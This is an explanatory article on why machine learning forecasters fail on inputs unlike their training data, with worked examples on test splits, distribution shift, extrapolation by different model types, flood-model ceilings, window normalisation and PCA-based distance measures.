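# How Machine Learning Forecasters Fail Outside Their Training Data

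## Forecasting from past data and what counts as outside it

A machine learning forecaster is a computer model that predicts a future or not yet observed quantity from information available now. A fitting procedure derives its rule from records of past cases, instead of developers writing the rule by hand. Grid operators use such models to estimate tomorrow's electricity demand, hospitals use them for admissions, and weather services use them for the paths of storms. All of these models share the weakness that the rule is based on whatever cases someone recorded, yet it produces a number for any input, including inputs unlike any recorded case. A user cannot tell from the number alone which kind of input produced it.

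### A function fitted to past cases

A forecaster is a function that takes a list of numbers x, the values of its predictors, and returns an estimate ŷ of the outcome y. Developers fit the function to past pairs of x and y, called the training data, by adjusting its internal parameters until ŷ comes close to y across those pairs. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) did this for a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*. Their predictors included the ship's speed, its draft (how deep the hull sits in the water), wind and waves. The outcome was the fuel flow of the main engines in litres per hour, and they had about 3.9 million records, one per second of steady cruising. Other forecasters take past values of the series they predict as input. Those that Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) studied in *On the Role of Reversible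 Instance Normalization* map a window of past values to future ones, for example the last 168 values to the next 24.

To judge the result, developers keep some past cases out of the fitting. These are the test data. A common score is the root mean square error, or RMSE, over the n test cases:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² )

Root mean squared error has the same units as the outcome, and because it squares the errors before averaging them, a few large errors raise it more than many small ones.

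A low RMSE on test data is evidence of low error on new cases only if the test data come from the same population as those cases, just as an opinion poll must sample the population it is meant to describe. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) gives the standard form of such guarantees as L_P ≤ L̂ + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here L̂ is the average error on a sample of independent cases from some distribution P, and L_P is the expected error over that same distribution. If next year's cases come from another distribution, the inequality still holds for P but does not bound the error on those cases.

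### Random and chronological test sets

The choice of test data determines which population the score describes. In a random split, developers shuffle all the records and set aside, for example, a fifth of them. In a chronological split, they set aside the latest fifth to test the model on a period it was not fitted on.

Chittamuru and colleagues tested models on the same ship records using a random split and a chronological split. Under the random split, a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, had an RMSE of 17.38 litres per hour, against 77.24 for ridge regression, a weighted sum of the predictors with a penalty on large weights. Under the chronological split, ridge regression's error fell to 65.02, while the forest's rose to 187.81, worse than always predicting the test period's average consumption. Redrawing the random split ten times barely changed any of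 the scores, so repeating it would not have revealed the problem.

The reason is that a ship's state barely changes from one second to the next. Shuffling puts a near-duplicate of almost every test record into the training data, so a flexible model can score well by copying the value from that near-duplicate. The later months were not simply harder to predict, since the ridge model improved on them. Part of the forest's loss of accuracy came from its default settings. After tuning, its error on the later period was between 114 and 128 litres per hour, still much higher than that of ridge regression. These results come from one ship over less than a year.

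Whether a random split misleads depends on the data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared random splits with walk-forward evaluation, in which the test cases always come after the training cases, and controlled for the smaller training sets in walk-forward testing. The two methods agreed on foreign-exchange data but differed substantially where fraud patterns evolved or sensors degraded. *bioLeak* (2026) gives the general rule that the split has to match the prediction task. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) found that random splits generally gave better models than chronological ones when used to separate training data from validation data, the cases developers use to choose between versions of a model. One suspected cause is that a chronological split leaves the most recent cases out of training. This finding applies to building a forecaster,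 and a random test set drawn from last month's records is still the wrong sample for estimating how far off the forecaster will be next month.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that produces the data a model meets in use. Data recorded over time normally shift to some degree. In *TIFO*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the distribution of a window of data as p(x|t), which depends on the time t, so training and test windows come from different distributions whenever conditions change. Berthelier and colleagues give the examples of electricity consumption and road traffic, which often grow over the years. They also note that data can shift with location, since two solar installations can produce quite different amounts of power.

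The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), where P(X) describes how often different inputs occur and P(Y|X) describes which outcomes follow a given input. An ice-cream kiosk, for example, might forecast its sales from the day's temperature. A hot summer has more 30 °C days, but each one brings the same sales as before. This is covariate shift, a change in P(X) alone. If a rival then opens across the road and sales on a 30 °C day halve while the weather stays the same, P(Y|X) has changed, which is called concept shift.

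The distinction depends on which predictors the model uses. If the kiosk's model had included the number of rivals nearby, the opening would have been a change in an input, with no precedent in the training data.

A single event can also change both parts. Suppose the kiosk's thermometer starts to read three degrees too high. The recorded temperatures rise, so P(X) changes. P(Y|X) changes too, because a recorded 25 °C now means a real 22 °C, and sales are those of a cooler day. Huang and colleagues list sensor recalibration as a cause of covariate shift, though they say that in practice the two kinds of shift are often impossible to separate. Their classification holds only if the input is taken to be the true temperature, but the forecaster has only the reading.

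No check that uses inputs alone can detect pure concept shift, in which P(X) stays the same. Any statistic computed from the inputs has the same distribution before and after the change, so a warning system based on it will go off exactly as often as before. Huang and colleagues restate a bound on a model's error under new conditions that reflects the same limit. It contains two terms for the shift. One, which requires no outcomes, compares how much plausible models disagree with each other on old and on new inputs. The other covers the change in how outcomes arise from inputs. Estimating it requires outcomes from the new conditions, which arrive a week after each forecast if the model predicts a week ahead.

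Real data contain cases that look like this. Berthelier and colleagues show stretches of one customer's electricity use that are nearly alike but continue quite differently. The household may have had guests or gone on holiday, and the model had no predictor for either, so such a pair does not prove that the relation itself changed. Either way, the person relying on the forecast gets a large error on a familiar input.

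### Range, hull and density

Shift is a property of a whole stream of cases, while an out-of-distribution input is a single case that would be very improbable under the distribution of the training data. The kiosk's hot summer can be a shift without containing any such input, if every temperature has occurred before and only the frequencies are new. An extremely unusual day can also occur when the process has not changed.

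Extrapolation means predicting for an input beyond the region that the training data cover. The term also has an older sense, predicting the future of a series from its past, which *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) traces to Kolmogorov and Wiener. Every forecast extrapolates in the older sense, but its error depends on where the input lies among past inputs. There are at least three ways to define "beyond".

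The simplest definition uses the range. An input is outside the training data if any predictor is below its minimum or above its maximum in that data. The second definition counts an input as outside if it is not in the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. With one predictor the hull is the same as the range, and with two it is the polygon formed by a rubber band stretched around the points. A point is in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The third definition uses density and counts an input as outside where training cases are very rare or absent.

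These differ whenever predictors are correlated. For example, a mountain hotel that opens only in midwinter and midsummer might forecast its daily electricity use from outdoor temperature and hours of daylight. Its past winter days range from −10 to 2 °C with 8.5 to 10 hours of light, and its summer days from 14 to 27 °C with 14 to 16 hours.

| New day | Within both ranges | Inside the hull | Close to past days |
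|---|---|---|---|
| Warm spell in January: 15 °C, 9 hours | yes | no | no |
| Early opening in March: 8 °C, 12 hours | yes | yes | no |
| Hottest day so far: 27.5 °C, 15 hours | no | no | yes |

The January day passes a check on each variable separately, since the hotel has had days of 15 °C and days with 9 hours of light, though never both together. The March day is inside the hull because it is exactly halfway between a winter day of 2 °C with 10 hours of light and a summer day of 14 °C with 14 hours, but it falls in a gap where the hotel has no data. The record-breaking day fails both geometric tests by half a degree, yet it is probably the easiest of the three to forecast.

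### The hull as a test for extreme questions

Political scientists applied the convex hull to practical questions well before the current debate about neural networks. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) examined what-if questions put to statistical models, such as what would happen to a country if its form of government changed. The data described countries year by year through variables like trade openness, infant mortality and degree of democracy. Canada as an autocracy in 1996 fell outside the hull of these data, which included autocracies and countries like Canada but no autocracy that resembled Canada in the other respects. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 fell inside.

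King and Zeng then switched every full democracy in the data to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy. Only 28.4% of the 5,814 hypothetical cases were inside the hull. Even those cases had, on average, little more than 8% of the real observations nearby by their distance measure, so data were often sparse inside the hull too.

Their reason for worrying about distance is a short piece of mathematics. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that fit the data about equally well and give nearly the same prediction at the centre of the data, X*. Assume that the output of g₁ changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance, and that of g₂ by at most L₂. Moving from X* to a new point x, each prediction can drift from the common value by at most its own rate times the distance, so that, approximately,

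‖g₁(x) − g₂(x)‖ ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · ‖x − X*‖

The maximum possible disagreement between two models grows in proportion to the distance from the data, and no test on the existing data can show which model is right far from it. The models may well agree there, but both may still be wrong.

A prediction for a point outside the hull therefore depends on the assumed form of the model, and if that form were correct, the prediction would be reliable beyond the data. In a later exchange with critics, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) conceded that their measures may be too conservative for a researcher whose assumptions are true, but replied that researchers are usually not certain of their assumptions.

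### Why the hull fails with many predictors

The convex hull of the training data is a usable, if rough, criterion with half a dozen predictors, but with hundreds it no longer distinguishes between new cases, because nearly all of them fall outside it. A point is inside the hull only if it lies within the range of the training data along every direction, including those that combine several predictors. The chance that a new case has a higher or lower value of a given predictor than all 1,000 training cases is 2 in 1,001. With 100 independent predictors, the chance that this happens for at least one is about 18%. The new case could also fall outside the range along any of the infinitely many directions that combine predictors.

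Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread uniformly in a ball of d dimensions. If there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training points goes to zero as d grows. At 100 dimensions that threshold is roughly eleven trillion. The team also used real data from ImageNet, a collection of photographs. They passed a million training images through a trained neural network that turns each image into 512 numbers, then measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull when they kept only some of those numbers. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

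These test images came from the same collection as the training images, and networks of this kind classify such images well. An alarm based on the hull would therefore go off for nearly every case, easy or hard. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate how well a model will do. The argument applies directly to forecasting, because an input window of 168 past values, as in the electricity forecasters above, is a point in 168 dimensions. It does not apply to a model with two or three predictors.

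*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) objects that data such as images often occupy a much lower-dimensional surface within the space of all possible inputs. This makes new points more likely to fall inside the hull only if the surface is flat. When Balestriero and colleagues tested points along a bent curve with a single underlying coordinate, the number of training points needed to keep new ones inside still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve passed through. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions around it made no difference. For example, forecasters often encode the time of day as a position on a circle, a curved surface, so that 23:59 and 00:01 are neighbours. Any new time then lies outside the polygon formed by the earlier ones, however many there are and however close the nearest.

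The objection is better taken as a case against treating membership as yes-or-no. For someone using a forecast at 12:01, being a minute away from a recorded point matters more than being outside the polygon. A useful warning has to measure how far an input lies from past cases and in which direction. One attempt uses distances computed from principal components, the main directions in which the training data vary. The hull result still matters for models with many predictors. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, which also found most test images well outside the hull, points out that a classifier's performance then depends partly on how its decision boundaries continue beyond the training data. For a forecaster, the counterpart is the shape of the fitted function outside the hull, which differs greatly between types of model.

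## What each kind of model predicts beyond its training range

Suppose a pump fills a tank at two cubic metres an hour, and an engineer records the volume y after x hours, every hour from x = 0 to x = 10. The eleven records follow y = 2x exactly, and the average volume is 10 cubic metres. The engineer fits several models to these records and uses each to predict the volume after 15 hours. The predictions range from 10 to 30 cubic metres, and the engineer cannot tell from the records which is right. The true volume is 30 cubic metres if the tank is large enough, but only 20 if that is all the tank can hold, since it would have been full for five hours.

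### Lines, trees and Gaussian processes

Linear regression finds the a and b in ŷ = a + bx that minimize the sum of squared errors. Here a = 0 and b = 2, so the model predicts 30 at x = 15 and 200 at x = 100. A line has the same slope everywhere, so the trend continues without end, and so does any error in the slope. If a line passes through the centre of the data at x = 5 but has a slope of 2.1 instead of 2, its error grows from 0.5 at x = 10 to 1 at x = 15 and 10 at x = 105.

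A decision tree divides the training cases into groups with a series of thresholds, such as "x above 8.5", and predicts the average outcome of the group a new case falls into. If the last group contains x = 9 and x = 10, with an average outcome of 19, the tree predicts 19 for every x above 8.5, even x = 1,000. The fitting procedure places no threshold beyond the largest training value because there are no cases there to separate. The tree also cannot predict more than 20, the largest training outcome, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

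A random forest fits each of its trees to a random resample of the records. About a third of the resamples leave out x = 10, so their trees predict at most 18. With fully grown trees, the forest's average at x = 15 is about 19. Boosted models add up the outputs of many small trees. Each tree is flat beyond its last threshold, so the sum is flat too, although it is not strictly an average.

A Gaussian process treats the outcomes at nearby inputs as correlated, and lets that correlation fade with distance. Its prediction is

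ŷ(x) = m + Σ αᵢ · exp( −(x − xᵢ)² / (2ℓ²) )

where m is a constant mean, here 10, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights αᵢ so that the curve passes through the training points. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the influence of a training point fades. With ℓ = 1, the nearest record to x = 15 is five length scales away, and its exponential term is e^(−12.5), or about 0.000004. All the other terms are smaller still, so the sum almost vanishes and the model returns 10.00. With a longer length scale, the fitted trend persists further before it fades. If the engineer replaces the constant mean with a straight line, the same model gives 30.

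A user can predict these behaviours from the model's form before seeing any new case. They illustrate King and Zeng's point that a prediction outside the data depends on the model's assumed form. The forest does best if the tank holds 20 cubic metres, and the line does best if the tank is large.

### Networks of rectified linear units

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. In the most common type of network, each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), written max(0, w·x + b). It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is made of straight pieces that meet at kinks, where a unit switches on or off.

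Far from the data, the network's output along any ray from the origin eventually becomes a straight line, with no further kinks. For an input tv, where v is a fixed direction and t grows, a unit in the first layer receives t(w·v) + b. The bias b doesn't grow with t, so once t is large enough, the sum stops changing sign and the unit stays either on or off. Every output of the first layer is then a linear function of t, and the same argument applies to each later layer in turn.

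This does not settle where the last kink lies. The network 2·max(0, x) fits the tank records perfectly and gives 30 at x = 15. The network 2·max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 12) fits them equally well, because its second unit is off throughout the training data, but it gives 21 at x = 15. The training procedure determines which of the many possible networks the developer gets. The usual procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that when a network with one hidden layer is trained this way, its slope along any direction approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, trained in infinitesimal steps on squared error.

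The researchers tested ordinary networks with two or four layers on more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions, took 100 predictions along each one beyond the edge of the training data, and fitted a straight line to them. In more than 96% of cases, the line explained over 99% of the variation in the predictions. The predictions therefore became linear almost immediately outside the training data, much closer to it than the architecture alone would require.

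A network that continues in a straight line beyond its training data is right only if the true relation is also straight there. If a network is trained on y = x² for x from 0 to 10 and continues with the curve's slope at x = 10, which is 20, it predicts 200 at x = 15, where the true value is 225, and 500 at x = 30, where the true value is 900. Xu and colleagues found large errors of this kind for quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

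Xu and colleagues proved a more favourable result for linear relations, provided that the training data extend in every direction from the origin. The tank records do not meet this condition because x is never negative. Subtracting the training averages from x and y, a routine step, gives y′ = 2x′ for x′ from −5 to 5, which does meet it. The condition is harder to satisfy with many predictors. When Xu and colleagues held one predictor constant in the training data, or let some predictors take only positive or only negative values, errors outside the data rose sharply even though the true relation was linear. Correlated predictors cause similar trouble because some combinations never occur in the training data, like the warm day with little daylight at the mountain hotel.

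### Drift towards the average

Xu and colleagues tested networks with at most 32 predictors. There is evidence that networks with thousands of inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, behave quite differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the outputs of such networks often move towards a single constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. Under squared error, the best such prediction is the value c that minimises Σ(c − yᵢ)². Setting the derivative 2Σ(c − yᵢ) to zero shows that c is the average of the training outcomes, which for the tank would be 10.

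They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on altered versions or versions from other sources, such as sketches after training on photographs. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The classifier scored 0.5 if it could not distinguish the two and 1 if it always could. As this score rose, the networks' outputs came closer to the best constant, and this held for three different measures of training error.

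Kang and colleagues' explanation is that an unfamiliar input produces a smaller signal inside the network than a familiar one. Training adjusts the weights to respond to the directions in which the training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input has less of its content along those directions, so each layer passes on a smaller signal. By the last layers, the signal comes mostly from the biases, which do not depend on the input. The researchers also calculated what the final layers would output if they received no signal, and the result was close to the best constant.

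The output grows without limit in one finding and returns to the average in the other because the two findings concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. A toy network can show both. Suppose two predictors always rise and fall together in the training data, with values from −5 to 5, and the fitted network computes 10 + x₁ + x₂, where 10 is the average outcome. The familiar input (3, 3) gives 16. The input (30, 30) has the same pattern at ten times the size and gives 70. The input (3, −3) is no larger than (3, 3), but its pattern never occurred in training. The two predictors cancel, so the network returns the average, 10.

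A network's forecast is more likely to grow linearly when an input moves far out along a direction to which the network responds, as when demand grows well past its historical maximum. The forecast is more likely to drift towards the average when a high-dimensional input has ordinary magnitudes in an unfamiliar arrangement. A window of 168 past values can be unusual in both ways, and then neither pattern reliably describes the forecast. Kang and colleagues did not test time series, and they say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

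They also report exceptions. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the average when the team blurred the pictures, but adding speckled noise pushed its estimates up and away from the average, possibly because the network treated rough texture as wrinkles. Images deliberately altered to mislead a digit classifier also pushed its outputs further from the constant. In both exceptions, the unfamiliar input activated directions the network was sensitive to.

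### A ceiling inside flood models

Some networks use units whose output levels off for large inputs, which is called saturation. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises steeply near zero but never goes above 1 or below −1, so increasing an already large input barely changes the output. Xu and colleagues found that feedforward networks built from tanh units extrapolated well when the true function was itself made of tanh curves and the training range was wide enough, but not for the other functions they tried.

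Saturation matters in practice because it is built into the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which hydrologists use to compute a river's flow from the preceding year of weather. An LSTM reads the weather one day at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, the cell state c, which summarises the earlier days. On day t it computes, for each number in the list,

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

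hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The term gₜ contains the new information from that day. The factors f, i and o are gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the day's weather and the previous output. The forget gate f controls how much of the old state remains, the input gate i how much new information enters, and the output gate o how much of the state the network passes on. The forecast is a weighted sum of the outputs hⱼ plus a constant, ŷ = b + Σ wⱼhⱼ. Since every hⱼ lies between −1 and 1, the forecast cannot exceed b + Σ|wⱼ|, however much rain falls. With 64 units, weights of 0.5 and b = 1, for example, the limit would be 33.

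Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated this ceiling for LSTMs trained on ten years of daily data from 196 Swiss river catchments. They measured flow in millimetres per day, the daily volume of water divided by the catchment's area, so that it can be compared directly with rainfall. The average ceiling of their five networks was 73 mm per day. The networks could not reproduce the higher flows in their own training data, which occurred on 66 days and included a flood of 183 mm.

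The team then tested the response to rain heavier than any in the test period. They replaced the recorded rain on 201 very wet dates in 25 catchments with official Swiss estimates of the rainfall expected once in 50, 100 and 300 years. The highest flow the LSTMs predicted was 60 mm, in response to 304 mm of rain in one day. Even 1,000 mm a day for several days did not raise it. In the three events with the strongest runoff, the 300-year rainfall was 39% higher than the 50-year rainfall, but the forecast peak was only 6% higher. Hydrologists would normally expect the peak to rise by a larger percentage than the rainfall, because a larger share of additional rain runs off once the ground is saturated.

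The tanh function explains only part of this. In the one-day events, at most about half to three-quarters of the units were close to their limits, and heavier rain barely changed that share. Baste and colleagues traced much of the remaining effect to the gates. When rainfall is extreme, the sum inside an input gate can become so negative that the gate closes. The product iₜ · gₜ is then near zero, so the rain adds almost nothing to the cell state. In other cases, the forget gate discarded most of the information about earlier days.

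Larger networks and more data raised the limit on the flow the networks could predict, but their highest actual prediction was still well below the largest flood in their training data.

| LSTM and training data | Ceiling (mm/day) | Highest forecast (mm/day) | Largest flow in training (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 units, Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 units, Switzerland | 120 | 75 | 183 |
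| 256 units, Switzerland and United States | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Baste and colleagues also tried a training objective that gave extra weight to the largest errors. The ceiling rose to about 101 mm, but the highest forecasts did not rise to match, and overall accuracy fell. A newer variant with exponential gates had a lower ceiling than the original. Baste and colleagues suspect that the training contributes more to the problem than the architecture does. Floods above the ceiling made up about 0.01% of the training data, so getting them wrong adds little to a network's total training error. The experiments could not separate this cause from others.

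The team compared the pure LSTM with a hybrid, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional hydrological model that stores water and releases it in proportion to the amount stored. The hybrid's forecast peaks in the same three events rose by 51%, roughly in line with the rain. But the pure LSTM did better on the ordinary test period, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.84 against the hybrid's 0.79. On this score, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Choosing between the models by that score would have selected the pure LSTM, despite the ceiling on its forecasts.

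No one has observed the flows these artificial storms would cause, so the experiment can show that a response is implausible but not how wrong it is. The team also changed only the rainfall and left temperature and sunshine as recorded, which creates combinations that may not occur in nature. Neither objection affects the comparison with the 183 mm flood, because that was a real event in the training data.

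*HydroTuring* (2026), a set of tests for whether hydrological models respect physical laws, found a similar response in an LSTM flood forecaster with publicly released weights. When rain was added in steps up to ten times the largest storm, the model predicted that only 35 of the 526 mm added would become runoff. The model passed some simpler checks, such as predicting more runoff from a wetter catchment.

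### Floods left out of the training data

In an earlier study, *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about LSTMs after testing them on real floods in 498 US catchments. They trained the LSTMs on years when the river's highest flow was of a size it reaches at least once every five years on average, and tested them on years with rarer floods. They compared the LSTMs with the Sacramento model, a conventional model calibrated on the same years, and with the US National Water Model, which simulates the physical processes in more detail.

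In the years with rare floods, the LSTM's median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was 0.81, against 0.66 for the Sacramento model and 0.67 for the National Water Model. All three models underestimated the highest 2% of flows, the LSTM by about 17%, the National Water Model by 20% and the Sacramento model by 31%. On the annual peaks, the LSTM had the smallest average error except for floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years, where the National Water Model had a slightly smaller one. That model had an advantage because its developers had not excluded large floods from its calibration.

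Frame and colleagues also tested an LSTM constrained to conserve water, so that rain could not disappear inside the network. They expected the constraint to help with unprecedented storms, but the constrained LSTM did worse than the ordinary one in years with rare floods. Conservation alone evidently does not explain why the Swiss hybrid model responded to heavier rain.

A model with a ceiling can still be the most accurate one if the other models make larger errors, so these results do not contradict the Swiss ones. The Swiss test was also more severe, because it was designed to push the networks to their limits. Frame and colleagues fitted a single LSTM to all the catchments, so a flow that was unprecedented for a dry catchment may have been common in a wet one, and well below any ceiling. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation* (2025)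 compared hybrid models with LSTMs on extreme events and found similar accuracy in most cases. In the most extreme cases, the hybrid models had slightly smaller errors and produced higher peaks.

### Removing the level and scale of each window

Many forecasters of time series avoid part of the problem by changing what the model receives. Per-window normalisation computes the mean m(x) and the standard deviation s(x) of the input window x, subtracts the mean from every value and divides by the standard deviation. The model, g, makes its forecast from these standardised values. A final step multiplies that forecast by s(x) and adds m(x) to return it to the original units. The complete forecaster is

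f(x) = s(x) · g( (x − m(x)) / s(x) ) + m(x)

Suppose all the training series fluctuate around 100, and one window is 98, 102, 98, 102. Its mean is 100 and its standard deviation is 2, so g receives −1, 1, −1, 1. If g returns −1 as the next value, the forecast is 2 · (−1) + 100 = 98. A new series, about a hundred times higher than anything in training, has the window 9,950, 10,050, 9,950, 10,050. Its mean is 10,000 and its standard deviation is 50, so g receives exactly the same input as it did for the training window and again returns −1. The forecast is 50 · (−1) + 10,000 = 9,950.

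In general, multiplying a window by a positive number a and adding any number b changes the forecast in exactly the same way:

f(ax + b) = a · f(x) + b

To prove this, take the mean first. The average of the values axᵢ + b is a · m(x) + b. Each value's deviation from the new mean is therefore axᵢ + b − a · m(x) − b = a(xᵢ − m(x)), which is a times the old deviation. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared deviation, so for positive a it becomes a · s(x). Dividing the new deviations by the new standard deviation cancels a, and the standardised window z is the same as before. It follows that g(z) is the same as before, and

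f(ax + b) = a · s(x) · g(z) + a · m(x) + b = a · f(x) + b

In the example, a = 25 and b = 7,500, and 25 · 98 + 7,500 is indeed 9,950. The proof requires s(x) > 0, which excludes flat windows. It also requires a > 0, because a negative a would flip the sign of every value in the standardised window, and g's output might then be quite different. The proof holds for any kind of model g.

In *Severe but Harmless*, a study of road traffic, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) give this proof for forecasters and note that image-processing researchers had already used the property. They checked it on two released models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. Doubling a real window exactly doubled the Chronos-2 forecast. Adding 1,000 to every value changed that model's error by 0.78%, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic. For TimesFM, the largest relative deviation was below 0.0000002.

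This property allows even a decision tree to continue a trend. Suppose the engineer forecasts the tank's next hourly volume from the last four readings. The window 0, 2, 4, 6 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √5, and the next reading is 8, which is √5 in standardised units. All the other training windows have the same standardised form and outcome, so the tree returns √5 for any input. At hour 15 the window is 22, 24, 26, 28, with a mean of 25 and the same standard deviation, and the forecast is √5 · √5 + 25 = 30. A tree fitted to the raw volumes could not have forecast more than 20. However, this forecast requires the readings for hours 11 to 14, which the original question did not supply.

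Suppose the tank can hold only 20 cubic metres. At hour 10 the last four readings are 14, 16, 18 and 20, and the model forecasts 22 for hour 11, although the volume will stay at 20. Once standardised, this window is identical to 0, 2, 4, 6, after which the volume kept rising, so the model must return the same standardised output for both. Normalisation has removed the level, which was the only sign that the tank was full. An hour later the readings are 16, 18, 20 and 20. The standardised form of this window never occurred in the training data, so g now has to extrapolate, and the tree, which still returns √5, forecasts about 22.2.

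Normalisation therefore helps only when a change adds a constant to the series or multiplies it by a positive constant. If weekend traffic is half of weekday traffic at every hour, the model receives the same standardised window and its forecast halves. If the morning peak disappears and the busiest hour moves to the afternoon, the standardised window changes, and the forecast depends on how g behaves on patterns outside its training data.

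## Measuring distance from the training data with principal components

Checking each predictor separately misses the warm January day at the mountain hotel, because only its combination of temperature and daylight is new. To catch such a day, a warning has to measure combinations of predictors. Principal component analysis (PCA) combines the predictors into new directions, called principal components, which are uncorrelated in the training data and ordered by how much those data vary along them. Developers can then measure how far a new input lies from the centre of the training data along these directions.

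Practitioners use such distances to mark out an applicability domain, the region of inputs for which they consider a model's predictions usable. *Assessing Model Applicability*, a guide to machine learning in clinical laboratories, lists measurement and labelling errors among the reasons an input may fall outside this domain. Chemists also depend on this kind of screening. Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022) point out in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* that new data in chemistry often come from groups absent from the training data.

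### From predictors to a percentile

The calculation has six steps:

1. Standardise the predictors. Subtract each predictor's training mean and divide by its training standard deviation, so that degrees and passenger numbers count on the same scale. The result is a list of numbers z.
2. Compute the covariance matrix S of the standardised training data. Its entry in row i and column j is the correlation between predictors i and j.
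3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of S, which satisfy S·vₖ = λₖ·vₖ. Each eigenvector vₖ is a direction of length 1, and these directions are the principal components. The eigenvalue λₖ is the variance of the training data along vₖ. Sort the components from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
4. Keep the first q components, where q is the smallest number whose eigenvalues add up to a chosen share of the total variance, such as 95%. With p standardised predictors, the total is p.
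5. Project the new input onto each component. Its score on component k is tₖ = vₖ · z.
6. Compute a distance from the scores and rank it among the distances of the training cases. The training distances form the reference distribution.

The last step is necessary because a distance of 5 may be large in one dataset and ordinary in another. An input at the 90th percentile is farther from the centre than 90% of the training cases.

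There are several ways to turn the scores into a distance. The plain distance is the straight-line distance from the training mean within the retained components:

d = √( t₁² + t₂² + … + t_q² )

The Mahalanobis distance divides each score by the standard deviation of the training data along that component, which is √λₖ:

D = √( t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + t_q²/λ_q )

A deviation therefore counts for more in directions where the training data barely vary. Statisticians call the square of this distance Hotelling's T². If no component is dropped (q = p), the formula is the same as D = √(zᵀS⁻¹z), because S⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors as S, with eigenvalues 1/λₖ.

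The residual distance measures the part of the input that the retained components cannot reproduce. It uses the scores on the dropped components:

r = √( t_{q+1}² + … + t_p² )

Instead of ranking T², a forecaster can compare it with an exact distribution. Ash and colleagues give this distribution for a new case from the training population, assuming that the predictors follow a multivariate normal distribution and that there are more training cases (n) than predictors (p). T² then equals (n+1)(n−1)p / (n(n−p)) times a variable with a standard F distribution. With two predictors and 100 training cases, 5% of new cases would have a Mahalanobis distance above 2.51. Many real predictors are far from normal, and ranking against the reference distribution does not require normality.

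### Two stations, two unusual days

Suppose a forecaster uses recent passenger numbers at two neighbouring train stations as its predictors. Both are standardised, and their correlation in the training data is 0.9. The covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (1.9, 1.9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1). The eigenvectors are therefore (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. Both stations become busier along the first component, and one becomes busier as the other becomes quieter along the second.

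On a festival day, both stations are two standard deviations above their means, so the input is (2, 2). Its scores are 4/√2 = 2.83 and 0. On another day, one station is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and the other is 1.5 below, which gives (1.5, −1.5). Its scores are 0 and 3/√2 = 2.12.

| Distance | Festival day (2, 2) | Mismatched day (1.5, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, both components | 2.83 | 2.12 |
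| Mahalanobis, both components | 2.05 | 6.71 |
| Plain or Mahalanobis, first component only | 2.83 or 2.05 | 0 |
| Residual, first component only | 0 | 2.12 |

The festival day is more unusual by plain distance, but the mismatched day is far more unusual by Mahalanobis distance. If the passenger numbers were normally distributed, about one day in eight would have a Mahalanobis distance of at least 2.05, the festival day's value, but only about one in six billion would reach the mismatched day's 6.71.

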